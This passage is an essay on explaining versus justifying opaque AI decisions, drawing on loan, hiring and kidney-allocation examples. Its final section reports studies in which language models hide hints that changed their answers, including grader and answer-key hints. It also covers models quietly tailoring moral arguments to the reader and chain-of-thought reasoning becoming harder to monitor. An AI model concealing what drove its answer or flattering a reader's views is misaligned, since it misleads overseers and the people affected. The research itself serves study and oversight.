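A bank can deal with much of this without explaining anything, by measuring errors separately for every group that is large enough and sending applicants from poorly predicted groups to an officer. But it has to decide which groups to check, and an explanation may suggest one that nobody had considered. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats this as one of two ways in which opacity matters in medicine, because opacity may undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases on which its developers tested it. In Grote's account, opacity may also worsen the decisions that doctors and models make together.

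A good record can also go out of date. Smart and colleagues describe how dragonflies find water by its polarised light. Oil polarises light more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck, though the same method was reliable where there was no oil. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10 to 40 percent, the network's overall accuracy falls from 94.3 to 86.2 percent, even though the network and its accuracy within each group stay the same. Smart and colleagues therefore advise anyone who relies on a model's record to keep checking that the model still fits the population.

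Checking a model's accuracy within each group isn't always enough. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia better than the alternatives rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from the patients it was saving. Measuring accuracy among asthmatics would not have revealed the danger, because the past data recorded how they fared with the extra care, and the hospital would have needed to know how they would fare without it. The researchers, Rich Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

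### What people do with accurate advice

In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Buijsman argues that this gives even those who think reliability is enough, because they care only about outcomes, a reason to want explanations. The outcomes depend on the decisions people make with a system, and people often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Explanations could help them tell good advice from bad and correct mistakes later.

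Much of this depends on experiments. In one, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. Buijsman reports that the system was 86 percent accurate, yet participants' accuracy fell from 55.5 percent to 53.9 percent after they saw its advice.

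The original study doesn't support this use of the figures. The system was right 86 percent of the time overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, eight that it had classified correctly and eight that it had classified incorrectly. Participants therefore saw advice that was right half the time, and would have scored 50 percent by always following it. The drop from 55.5 to 53.9 percent was also not statistically significant.

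A second group in the same study also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the output. The study had 199 participants in total.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

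Without explanations, people gave up a wrong answer 29.6 percent of the time and a correct one 28.1 percent of the time, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. With explanations, they accepted more of the good advice, and the bad advice did not mislead them significantly more often. Advice raised accuracy by 2.4 points in the group with explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points in the group without them. This difference was significant, although final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The study therefore gives some support to Buijsman's case for explanations, but not to his claim that very accurate advice made no difference.

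These figures allow a rough estimate of what 86 percent accurate advice would have done. Assume that participants and the system make mistakes independently, and that people switch as often as they did without explanations. Their accuracy after the advice would be

0.555 + (0.445 × 0.86 × 0.296) − (0.555 × 0.14 × 0.281) ≈ 0.65

The first bracket is the share of answers that correct advice changes from wrong to right, and the second is the share that wrong advice changes from right to wrong. For advice that is right half the time, the formula gives 54.3 percent, close to the 53.9 percent that Schemmer and colleagues observed. So accurate advice would probably have raised participants' accuracy by about 9 points, but left them 21 points below the system alone.

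### The recruiters

Buijsman's other main example is a field experiment from 2022, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, purely on the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from a system that was right in about 75 percent, about 85 percent or nearly all cases, and he told them how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

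| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Followed the recommendation | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | n/a | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly always correct | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

These figures come from Buijsman's regressions, which leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. He writes that recruiters did worse with the 85 percent system than with the 75 percent one. The difference was one percentage point, and one at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the systems had equal effects (p = 0.52). It came close to the usual threshold for significance only on a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The evidence that recruiters spent less time on each application with the 85 percent system is much stronger.

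Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Checking a candidate carefully takes effort C and always leads to the right decision. A recruiter checks only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds C. Suppose C is 0.2. If a recommendation has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, she checks and is always right. If the chance is 15 percent, she follows it and is right 85 percent of the time, so the more accurate system leads to worse decisions.

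The result depends on the assumption that effort guarantees success. Dell'Acqua notes that this is a simplification and expects the tension to remain in a more realistic model. But the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72.3 percent of the time, so someone with the system that was right 85 percent of the time would generally have done better by following it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes from the same table that the 85 percent system on its own would have beaten the recruiters who used it by about 11 points, so he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, partly because the instructions described the two systems in very similar words, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

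An argument based only on outcomes has a serious problem. If people make an accurate system's results worse, an institution could give them explanations, but it could also stop consulting them.

Buijsman cites further experiments in which people responded poorly to differences in accuracy. In one by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. In another, 758 management consultants used GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023. They did 40 percent better than consultants without it at developing product ideas, but 23 percent worse on a business problem for which the model lacked context. A short training session made their performance on that problem even worse.

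*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* gives more support to reliability. In this 2024 experiment on lie detection, participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth. A high-quality AI adviser made them more accurate whether or not the researchers disclosed its quality. A low-quality adviser made them less accurate than they were without help, but their accuracy recovered once they knew how reliable it was.

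### Whether explanations improve the outcome

Even if people use outputs badly, explanations may not help. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to follow a model, whether it was right or wrong. The paper proposes also showing people the case for the opposite output. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used a hotel-review task and paid or penalised participants according to their answers. Pressure improved their use of advice under some conditions and worsened it under others, so an explanation that helps in a low-pressure online study may not help a loan officer with a target to meet.

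Buijsman acknowledges that most studies of feature scores and counterfactuals find little or no improvement. He replies that participants in these studies were also no better at predicting what the model would do, so the methods had failed to make them understand it. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This is a fair defence of explanation as a goal, but it gives a bank little reason to use the methods that failed.

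Some evidence about explanations is more encouraging. Buijsman cites two studies in which people followed fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations designed to make the particular system's answers easier to check. In a study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after its accuracy fell. Explanations might therefore be most useful when a model's track record has gone out of date without anyone noticing. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate when they work with a model.

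Explanations could also help developers repair a model. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Buijsman admits that people could guess the cause without looking inside the model, since the moon and the light have a similar shape and colour, but he expects subtler mistakes to be harder to diagnose. He concedes that hopes of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to fix a network apart from retraining it.

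He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, even after accounting for people's mistakes in using it, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. His case then rests on other values, such as people's control over their own lives.

### Supporting roles for opaque models

Buijsman would let institutions use opaque models, but not to produce outputs that match the final decision, such as "refuse" or "this patient has sepsis", which a person then only approves or overrules. He thinks people should be able to explain the decision without referring to the model. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman reaches a compatible conclusion, finding a strong case against opaque systems that act on their own but not against every unexplained system.

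He gives three examples. A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors decide based on the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman had further examinations. This saved work and detected more cancers. In the third example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines all other claims without the system's help, so someone can give reasons for every rejection.

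The examples differ in how far they keep the model out of the decision. The insurer's arrangement keeps it out most completely, since nobody has much reason to contest a payment. In the screening study, a woman whom only the AI system flagged has to undergo further examinations, and the radiologist who read her scan cannot say what was wrong with it. Her later diagnosis may have an explanation even though the decision to call her back does not. Buijsman recognises that false alarms can have serious consequences. With sepsis, doctors can explain what they concluded from the tests, but if the system failed to suggest the test that mattered, they may be unable to say why.

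Giving a model only a supporting role can also make decisions less accurate. Dunne's bank could copy the insurer by approving everyone with a very low score and having officers decide the other applications without seeing the scores. If an officer refused him, she could tell him why. But suppose officers decide 400 of these applications and get 75 percent right, while the network would have gotten 85 percent right. The bank would then make 100 mistakes instead of 60. In some of the 40 additional mistakes, officers would refuse people who would have repaid.

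## Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Dunne's bank could give him reasons by having officers decide without the network, but they would make more mistakes. Under Babic and colleagues' proposal, the bank should keep the network and give him normative reasons for the refusal, which people can supply even when a model is opaque. It should stop looking for motivating reasons, because people cannot supply those for such a model. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

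### Why an explanation might not matter

Babic and colleagues begin with two uses of models in hospitals. One model resembles a deep network from Stanford University that predicts from health records whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. An important ethical question is whether to tell the patient the prediction, and a perfect explanation of the model would not answer it. The other model allocates donated organs. A patient who doesn't receive one may want to know whether the allocation is fair, and learning exactly how the software computed it might not tell him. Babic and colleagues infer that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using a model ethically. The examples show that it is not sufficient. They show less about whether it is necessary, because an explanation that doesn't answer a question by itself may still be part of the answer.

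Babic and colleagues try to fill this gap with the example of paracetamol, much as London uses aspirin to argue for reliability. They attribute people's trust in such poorly understood drugs to clinical trials and to the institutions that approve and supply the drugs. People would not trust a drug if they believed the regulator that approved it did not care about patients' safety.

But a doctor who recommends paracetamol can say why she is giving it to this patient. He has a headache, and the drug usually relieves headaches, though she doesn't know how. The bank cannot say which fact about Dunne corresponds to the headache. A closer comparison would be a machine that prescribed pills without anyone knowing what complaint they were for. If trials showed that its patients did better, it might be sensible to take the pills, but the doctor could cite only the trials as her reason for recommending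 them.

Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a rule is not enough for trusting it. They imagine a simple, readable rule for allocating organs that weighs accepted factors appropriately, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learns about the penalty for the car will trust the rule less.

That is true, but only because reading the rule exposed the fault. Suppose the same penalty were part of an opaque model. Half of all patients receive an organ within a year, but the penalty reduces this to 45 percent for the 1 percent who drive red sports cars. An auditor would need records of about 780 of these drivers, and therefore about 78,000 patients, to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. She would also have to think of checking which cars patients drive. The hospital could probably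 give a respectable medical reason for each driver who did not receive an organ. The example therefore supports transparency at least as much as it supports doing without it.

Babic and colleagues think appeal courts are a better analogy. In many American federal appeals, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and look for legal errors. They review the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, even if they suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Several sound legal arguments may support the same decision, and the judge herself may not know why she reached it. On this account, a decision should be judged by whether it is justifiable.

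In a footnote, they allow that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception matters more than they suggest. A bribed judge can write an excellent opinion, so if the bribe counts against her decision, good written reasons are not always enough to justify a decision. The cases also differ because the trial judge must defend her own decision, while an employee who writes a justification for the network's refusal of Dunne is defending a decision she didn't make. The analogy works better if the employee treats the output as advice and makes the decision herself.

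### The kidney queue

The main example is a queue for kidney transplants in which an algorithm has ranked 100 patients. Fifty are Black, between 21 and 30 years old, and in good health. The other fifty are White, between 51 and 60, and in poor health. The White patients fill places 1 to 50, and the Black patients fill the rest. Tom, a Black patient in place 57, wants to know why he was ranked there.

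Instead of giving Tom a LIME or SHAP explanation, Babic and colleagues would consider how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also insist that race must never count, whatever the consequences. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place in such an extreme case.

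The case is less clear than it looks because race, age and health coincide perfectly, so any rule that ranks people by age or health will also separate the races completely. The table is based on the assumptions that patients in poor health need a kidney more urgently and that younger, healthier patients would gain more years from one.

| Rule | Who gets places 1 to 50 |
|---|---|
| Most urgent need first | All the White patients |
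| Most years gained first | All the Black patients |
| Oldest first | All the White patients |
| White patients first | All the White patients |
| Lottery | Almost certainly a mixture |

Complete separation therefore doesn't prove racism, since the rule that would help Tom most also produces it. Putting the White patients first doesn't prove it either, because a hospital could defend giving priority to the most urgent cases. Babic and colleagues themselves use treating the sickest first as a plausible policy for a flu outbreak. But a hospital that preferred White patients because they are White would produce the same queue. Finding out which of these happened requires information that the queue doesn't contain.

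The hospital might defend the process by which it ranked the patients. Babic and colleagues consider the possibility that it assigned places at random, which would have given everyone an equal chance. They think a lottery could be justifiable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but that it seems wrong for kidneys in ordinary circumstances. In this case it would also be unbelievable. The probability that a fair lottery puts all 50 White patients first is

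1 / (number of ways to choose 50 places out of 100) ≈ 1 / 10²⁹

In a real lottery, the White patients would get between 20 and 30 of the first 50 places more than 95 percent of the time. A single coin toss between the two groups could easily produce Tom's queue, but only if somebody had first divided the patients into those groups. So the hospital cannot justify the result by describing a fair process unless that process took place.

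A decision-maker might instead defend how its decisions distribute benefits and harms. This distribution need not be racially even. In the flu example, the hospital discovers that it is four times as likely to refuse treatment to a Black patient as to a White one. The policy may still be justified if White patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness in Black patients. An even distribution doesn't guarantee a good justification either. If the hospital switched halfway through from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest, patients could still demand to know why, even if the totals came out balanced.

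Neither defence explains why Tom is 57th. If he swapped places with the patient at 52, who is also Black, the racial distribution would stay the same. Yet if the hospital receives 55 kidneys this year, Tom would get one at 52 but not at 57. To justify his place, the hospital could compare him with the patients near him, for example by showing that the patient at 52 is closer to kidney failure. Otherwise it needs a process so well justified that Tom should accept his place because the process produced it.

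### Publishing the goals and the tests

Design publicity, a proposal by Michele Loi and colleagues, would justify decisions by making the system's design process public. As Buijsman describes it, an institution would publish the goals of its system, how it translated them into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them, but would not have to explain the system's inner workings.

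Tom's hospital might announce that its goal is to save as many years of life as possible while giving priority to patients who would soon die without a transplant. It would state how many years of life it would give up to help one urgent patient, and how often its survival predictions are wrong for patients of each race. It would also have to show that it ran the same model on everyone. If a surgeon could have the model rerun until her brother got a better place on the waiting list, the published goals would no longer justify anyone's place.

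The choice of how to measure a goal is especially important. If a hospital measured patients' need for care by their past spending on treatment, people who couldn't afford treatment would look healthier than they were. Someone who knows about this choice can object to it without seeing the model's parameters.

Babic and colleagues ask for a moral argument that the decision is acceptable, and design publicity complements this by providing much of the information people need to debate that argument. Babic and colleagues deliberately leave open how to balance competing moral theories and what a justification should contain, so an institution could nominally meet their requirement by citing a few well-chosen principles. That is harder if the institution must also publish the measurements and the error rates.

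### Robbins's objection

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) raises a difficulty for this approach. He imagines a model that rejects one loan application because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and accepts another because the applicant has low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. Robbins argues that someone at the bank can use these explanations only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, in which case the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

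He directs this at explainable AI, but it also applies to justification. If the hospital already knows the reasons that put Tom in place 57, it is unclear what the algorithm contributed.

Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school could agree to admit students only on their grades and admission test scores, and still not know which combination best identifies talented students. This answers Robbins's objection as he states it, because a program needs numbers and a list of considerations doesn't provide them. Another weakness of his argument is that recognising a good reason is easier than listing every good reason in advance. Robbins accepts that a model could draw attention to something new, such as a link between eye colour and a disease. He says researchers could test the link and then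 write it into an ordinary program. However, they would still have to decide how much it should count.

However, the reply covers fewer models than Babic and colleagues need. A school that weighs only two considerations could probably use a formula everyone can read. Opaque models are most useful for scans, free text and records with thousands of entries, where the inputs are not a list of considerations anyone has approved.

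Acceptable considerations can also combine in unacceptable ways. A network given only grades and test scores might set a higher grade threshold for applicants with very high test scores, so that doing well on the test counts against them. Approving the two considerations does not amount to approving every way a network might combine them, so the school has to check for such reversals, which it can do by running the network on made-up applicants.

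### Good reasons and bad bases

Babic and colleagues present their view as a way of carrying out a suggestion by Robbins, who also thinks we should explain decisions rather than the systems that make them. But the two views differ more than this implies, because Robbins wants to know which considerations actually contributed to the result. He describes a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the pieces looking nicely balanced. The move may be the best on the board, and so justified, but nobody should take the player's advice about the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly label a man dangerous, but do so because of his race.

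A sound reason for one decision can therefore conceal a basis that will produce bad decisions elsewhere. It is also easy to find such reasons afterwards. Suppose Dunne's file contains 30 facts, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being something a bank could respectably cite against an applicant. The chance that the file contains at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

An employee who looks for a reason after the network has refused him will nearly always find one, even if the refusal was wrong.

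Reasons can conceal discrimination even when each one is true and relevant. Suppose the bank refuses women whose debts exceed 35 percent of their income, but refuses men only when their debts exceed 45 percent. A cautious bank might apply the lower limit to everyone, and a less cautious bank might apply the higher one. Every refusal letter cites the applicant's debts, and no letter looks objectionable by itself.

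A defender of justification can answer that someone should compare the letters. This works well when a bank has many applicants and gives measurable reasons. An auditor can take everyone with debts between 35 and 45 percent of income and see that the bank turned down the women and accepted comparable men, without knowing anything about the network. Comparison works poorly when an institution makes only a few decisions, or when the stated reason is something like "overall financial position", which makes it unclear which applicants are comparable.

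Babic and colleagues cannot wholly ignore the basis of an output. A commitment never to let race enter the calculation restricts what may produce the output. To check for a breach, the hospital could rerun the algorithm with each patient's race changed and then look for other inputs, such as addresses, that stand in for race. These checks require far less than a full explanation of the model, but they do require causal information about it, which no list of considerations in favour of the decision can replace.

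The better reply to the worry about bad bases is that a decision can rest on the reasons of the person who makes it. Babic and colleagues point out that a normative reason becomes a person's motivating reason when she acts on it. If an officer checks Dunne's debts, considers whether they are a good reason to refuse him, and would lend to him if they weren't, her decision rests on his debts even if the network's output rested on something else. This comes close to Buijsman's requirement that people be able to explain a decision without referring to the model. This reply doesn't help an institution whose employees write reasons for decisions that the output has already settled. One sign of this is that they rarely reverse an output for lack of a good reason. If an officer has justified 1,000 refusals in a row, her reasons probably aren't influencing what happens to applicants.

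### A justified policy and a particular refusal

Suppose the bank has published its goals and tests, compared its decisions across groups, and shown that its policy of refusing everyone who scores above 15 percent is fair and sensible. Dunne's sister then offers to guarantee his loan, but the application form has no space for guarantors. The policy is meant to avoid losses, and with the guarantee the bank would run almost no risk of one. The policy is still a good one, but it no longer gives an officer who knows about the guarantee a good reason to refuse Dunne.

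Under design publicity, a decision-maker can answer people who ask for exceptions by saying that an exception for one person would treat others unequally, and that the system would fail to achieve its goals if everybody who wanted an exception got one. This is a good answer to an applicant who simply wants the bank to ignore his score, but not to Dunne, because the bank could make the same exception for everyone with a reliable guarantor and would achieve its goals better by doing so.

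Other applicants have less to complain about. Some people who would have repaid will score above 15 percent even though the bank could not reasonably have discovered anything that sets them apart from those who default. The bank is mistaken about them, but it treats them as well as its information allows, so a justified policy does seem to justify refusing them.

The hardest cases are those in which the facts are complete and correct but the network has combined them badly. Buijsman argues that publishing information about a whole system helps people object to the system but leaves individual decisions hard to challenge, because people can't criticise reasoning they don't know. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) accepts that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but considers such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.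 Their rarity is relevant to whether every institution should have to explain every output, but it doesn't justify the decisions in those cases. If one refusal in 500 were of this kind, a bank that refused 50,000 people a year would have no adequate justification to offer 100 of them.

Lazar raises a different objection in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He argues that justifying a decision shows only that the decision is right, whereas exercising power also requires proper procedure and authority. Even an excellent case for imprisoning someone doesn't entitle a passer-by to lock him up. Babic and colleagues can partly accommodate this objection, since they allow a justification to appeal to the process as well as the outcome. But the justification must accurately describe the process that took place, as the supposed lottery for kidneys shows.

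*What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) holds that using opaque systems can breach duties of consideration towards the people affected. If so, the bank might also wrong Dunne by refusing him without anyone considering the reasons for doing so, even when good reasons exist.

### Checking the output against the reasons

Even if the hospital offers Tom excellent reasons, he may doubt that they have anything to do with his place in the queue. The hospital can partly test this. If it says that the algorithm gives priority to urgent cases, it can raise the urgency in one patient's record, leave everything else alone, and see whether the patient moves up. It can repeat the test for all 100 patients. This would show that urgency affects the ranking, but it wouldn't rule out other factors.

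The hospital can make a further check without access to the algorithm. Suppose that only urgency and expected benefit are acceptable considerations, each scored from 0 to 100, and that reasonable people would give urgency between 30 and 70 percent of the weight. The hospital can then calculate each patient's total with urgency weighted at 30 percent and again at 70 percent.

| Patient | Urgency | Benefit | Total if urgency counts 30% | Total if urgency counts 70% |
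|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 40 | 80 | 68 | 52 |
| Patient B | 70 | 60 | 63 | 67 |
| Patient C | 35 | 70 | 59.5 | 45.5 |

Tom ranks ahead of Patient B if benefit matters more than urgency, and behind if urgency matters more. The hospital can therefore defend either order by appeal to benefit or urgency, without knowing how the algorithm arrived at it. In such cases the reply about unknown weights succeeds, and people can justify a decision without explaining the model. The hospital still has to apply the same priority to every patient, rather than favouring urgency for some and benefit for others.

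Patient C needs a kidney less urgently than Tom and would benefit less from one. If the algorithm puts C first, no weighting of the two considerations can justify that order. The algorithm may have made a mistake, or it may have detected something important that is missing from the list of considerations. If its predictions have been very accurate, the hospital might reasonably suspect the latter. But until somebody finds out what it detected, the hospital can justify the decision to Tom only by citing the algorithm's record, which is the answer reliabilists would give him.

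## Reasons and moral verdicts written by language models

A language model can return a verdict and reasons for it in a single reply. If Tom's hospital asks one whether he or Patient C should get the next kidney, the reply may contain several fluent paragraphs about urgency, benefit and fairness. These look like the moral argument that an opaque ranking lacks. Before the hospital passes them on to Tom, it should find out whether they describe what produced the verdict and whether their argument is sound. It should also consider whether it may act on a moral verdict if nobody on its staff understands the grounds for it.

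### Planting a hint

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The model may have used information that this text leaves out, even though the text looks like a record of how it reached the answer.

The usual test is to plant something that changes the answer and then check whether the text acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in four steps:

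1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Early tests found that models' stated reasoning often omitted hints that had influenced their answers. Young reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggestion attributed to an expert could influence a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it in only 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

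Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and also depended on the hint. Larger models did not do consistently better.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
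| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates are not evidence that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39 to 74.8 percent between the two studies, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

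The rates depend heavily on how cases are counted. For the figures in the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When Young instead counted a case if certain key words appeared, and used other models only for the rest, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3 percent. A text can mention the professor and then present a calculation as if it alone had determined the answer. A loan officer who noted Dunne's accent in the file and then cited only his debts would be doing much the same.

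Some of the unacknowledged changes may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Suppose that 2 percent of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Only about 11 percent of answers changed after the hint about an earlier conversation, so nearly a fifth of those changes would have happened without it. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate for that hint from 35.5 percent to about 44 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

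Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) therefore seems right to test medical questions with hints towards both correct and wrong answers. If an earlier doctor has written "probably sepsis" in a patient's file, and a model then gives the same diagnosis while citing only the fever and blood pressure, the hospital may mistake a repetition of the doctor's opinion for an independent one.

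Patients and applicants usually see even less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final reply, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. A letter based on the final reply would therefore usually have omitted the hint.

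Researchers could train or adjust models to mention hints more often. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which tried this by altering models' internal activity, warns that mentioning hints more often may not make the reasoning more faithful. A model also misreports the cause of its answer if it cites a hint that had no effect.

### Arguments that fit the reader

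Moral questions are especially prone to this problem, because a model can shape its argument to suit the person asking. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on 100 scenarios, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added material that revealed the reader's outlook, which in some scenarios was either utilitarian (judging actions by their overall consequences) or deontological (holding that some duties apply whatever the consequences).

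The material appeared either in the user's message or in a document that the model seemed to have retrieved, such as an email chain. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. Gema and colleagues then measured how often an answer took the reader's side without any statement in the chain of thought that it would do so:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers on the reader's side × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the tailoring)

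If half of the answers take the reader's side, and this is stated in the reasoning for 60 percent of those, then 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) take the reader's side without stating it in the reasoning.

In all 15 models, the tailoring was recorded in the reasoning less often when the preference came from a retrieved document or was implicit. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with retrieved documents than with the user's message. Asking the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common with user messages.

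The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, since an answer can agree with a reader without being tailored to her. Gema and colleagues limited this overstatement by excluding scenarios in which the model took a firm position even without the added material. The excess for retrieved documents is harder to dismiss, because the wording was the same in both places.

Reading the chain of thought did little to expose the tailoring. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored how much each answer was tailored to the reader. It would score a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time. The chain of thought improved its performance by less than two points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it was in a retrieved document.

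A language model might give an argument about years of life saved to a hospital administrator whose emails stress efficiency, and an argument about patients' places in the queue to a colleague who stresses promises to patients. Each would find the argument agreeable and could not tell from the text that the other had received a different one.

### Removing the stated reasons

Another way to test a stated reason is to change the fact behind it and rerun the model, as Tom's hospital could do for urgency. If a patient supposedly doesn't qualify for a clinical trial because her kidney function is too low, editing her record to show a normal value should change the output.

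*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested several systems that match patients to clinical trials. After patient records were edited to resolve the stated reasons for exclusion, the output changed in only 26.6 percent of cases for the worst system and 65.0 percent for the best. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged about 80 percent of them valid. Even if every change in output occurred in a validly edited record, the rates among those records would be only about 33 and 81 percent.

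The output can stay the same even if the stated reason was true, because the patient may have failed to qualify on two grounds and the model's text included only one. She is still badly informed, like the loan applicant who buys a home and is then turned down over his income. Explicitly asking one of the systems to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate from 48.9 to 57.7 percent, which suggests that incomplete lists explain only part of the failure.

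The paper's remedy is to use the language model only to translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. A separate program then derives the output, so the reasons it reports are guaranteed to follow from the formulas. The translation can still contain errors, though in one test they affected only 10 of 363 outputs.

This works because somebody has already written the trial's criteria. For Tom's queue, the hospital would first have to write down how to weigh urgency against benefit, which is the moral question it hoped the model would answer.

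### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

All these tests rely on inspecting a model's chain of thought, which is less useful in newer models. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little ability to control what their written reasoning showed. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models would become harder to monitor in this way. Better initial training lets them solve more problems without written steps, and later stages of training can increase their control over the steps they write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

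Companies also withhold the text of their models' reasoning. For *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) could obtain only summaries of the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted. A hospital that buys access to such a model may therefore have no chain of thought to compare with the reasons in the reply. Tracing the model's internal features can't yet replace the missing text for an argument of several paragraphs.

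### Putting the argument to the test

The hospital could judge the reasons on their merits alone, since an argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it. This fits Babic and colleagues' view that normative reasons can justify a decision even when those reasons did not produce the output.

Henselmans and colleagues designed a way to do this for questions that have no agreed answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because neither course of action is clearly preferable. For each dilemma, they collected the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it, and applied the same procedure to both.

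A language model acting as judge first identified the type of argument. The types come from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who paired each with questions that anyone using it should be able to answer. For example, someone who argues from consequences should be able to say how likely those consequences are and whether other consequences support the opposite conclusion. The judge adapted these questions to the dilemma, and the model under test had to answer them.

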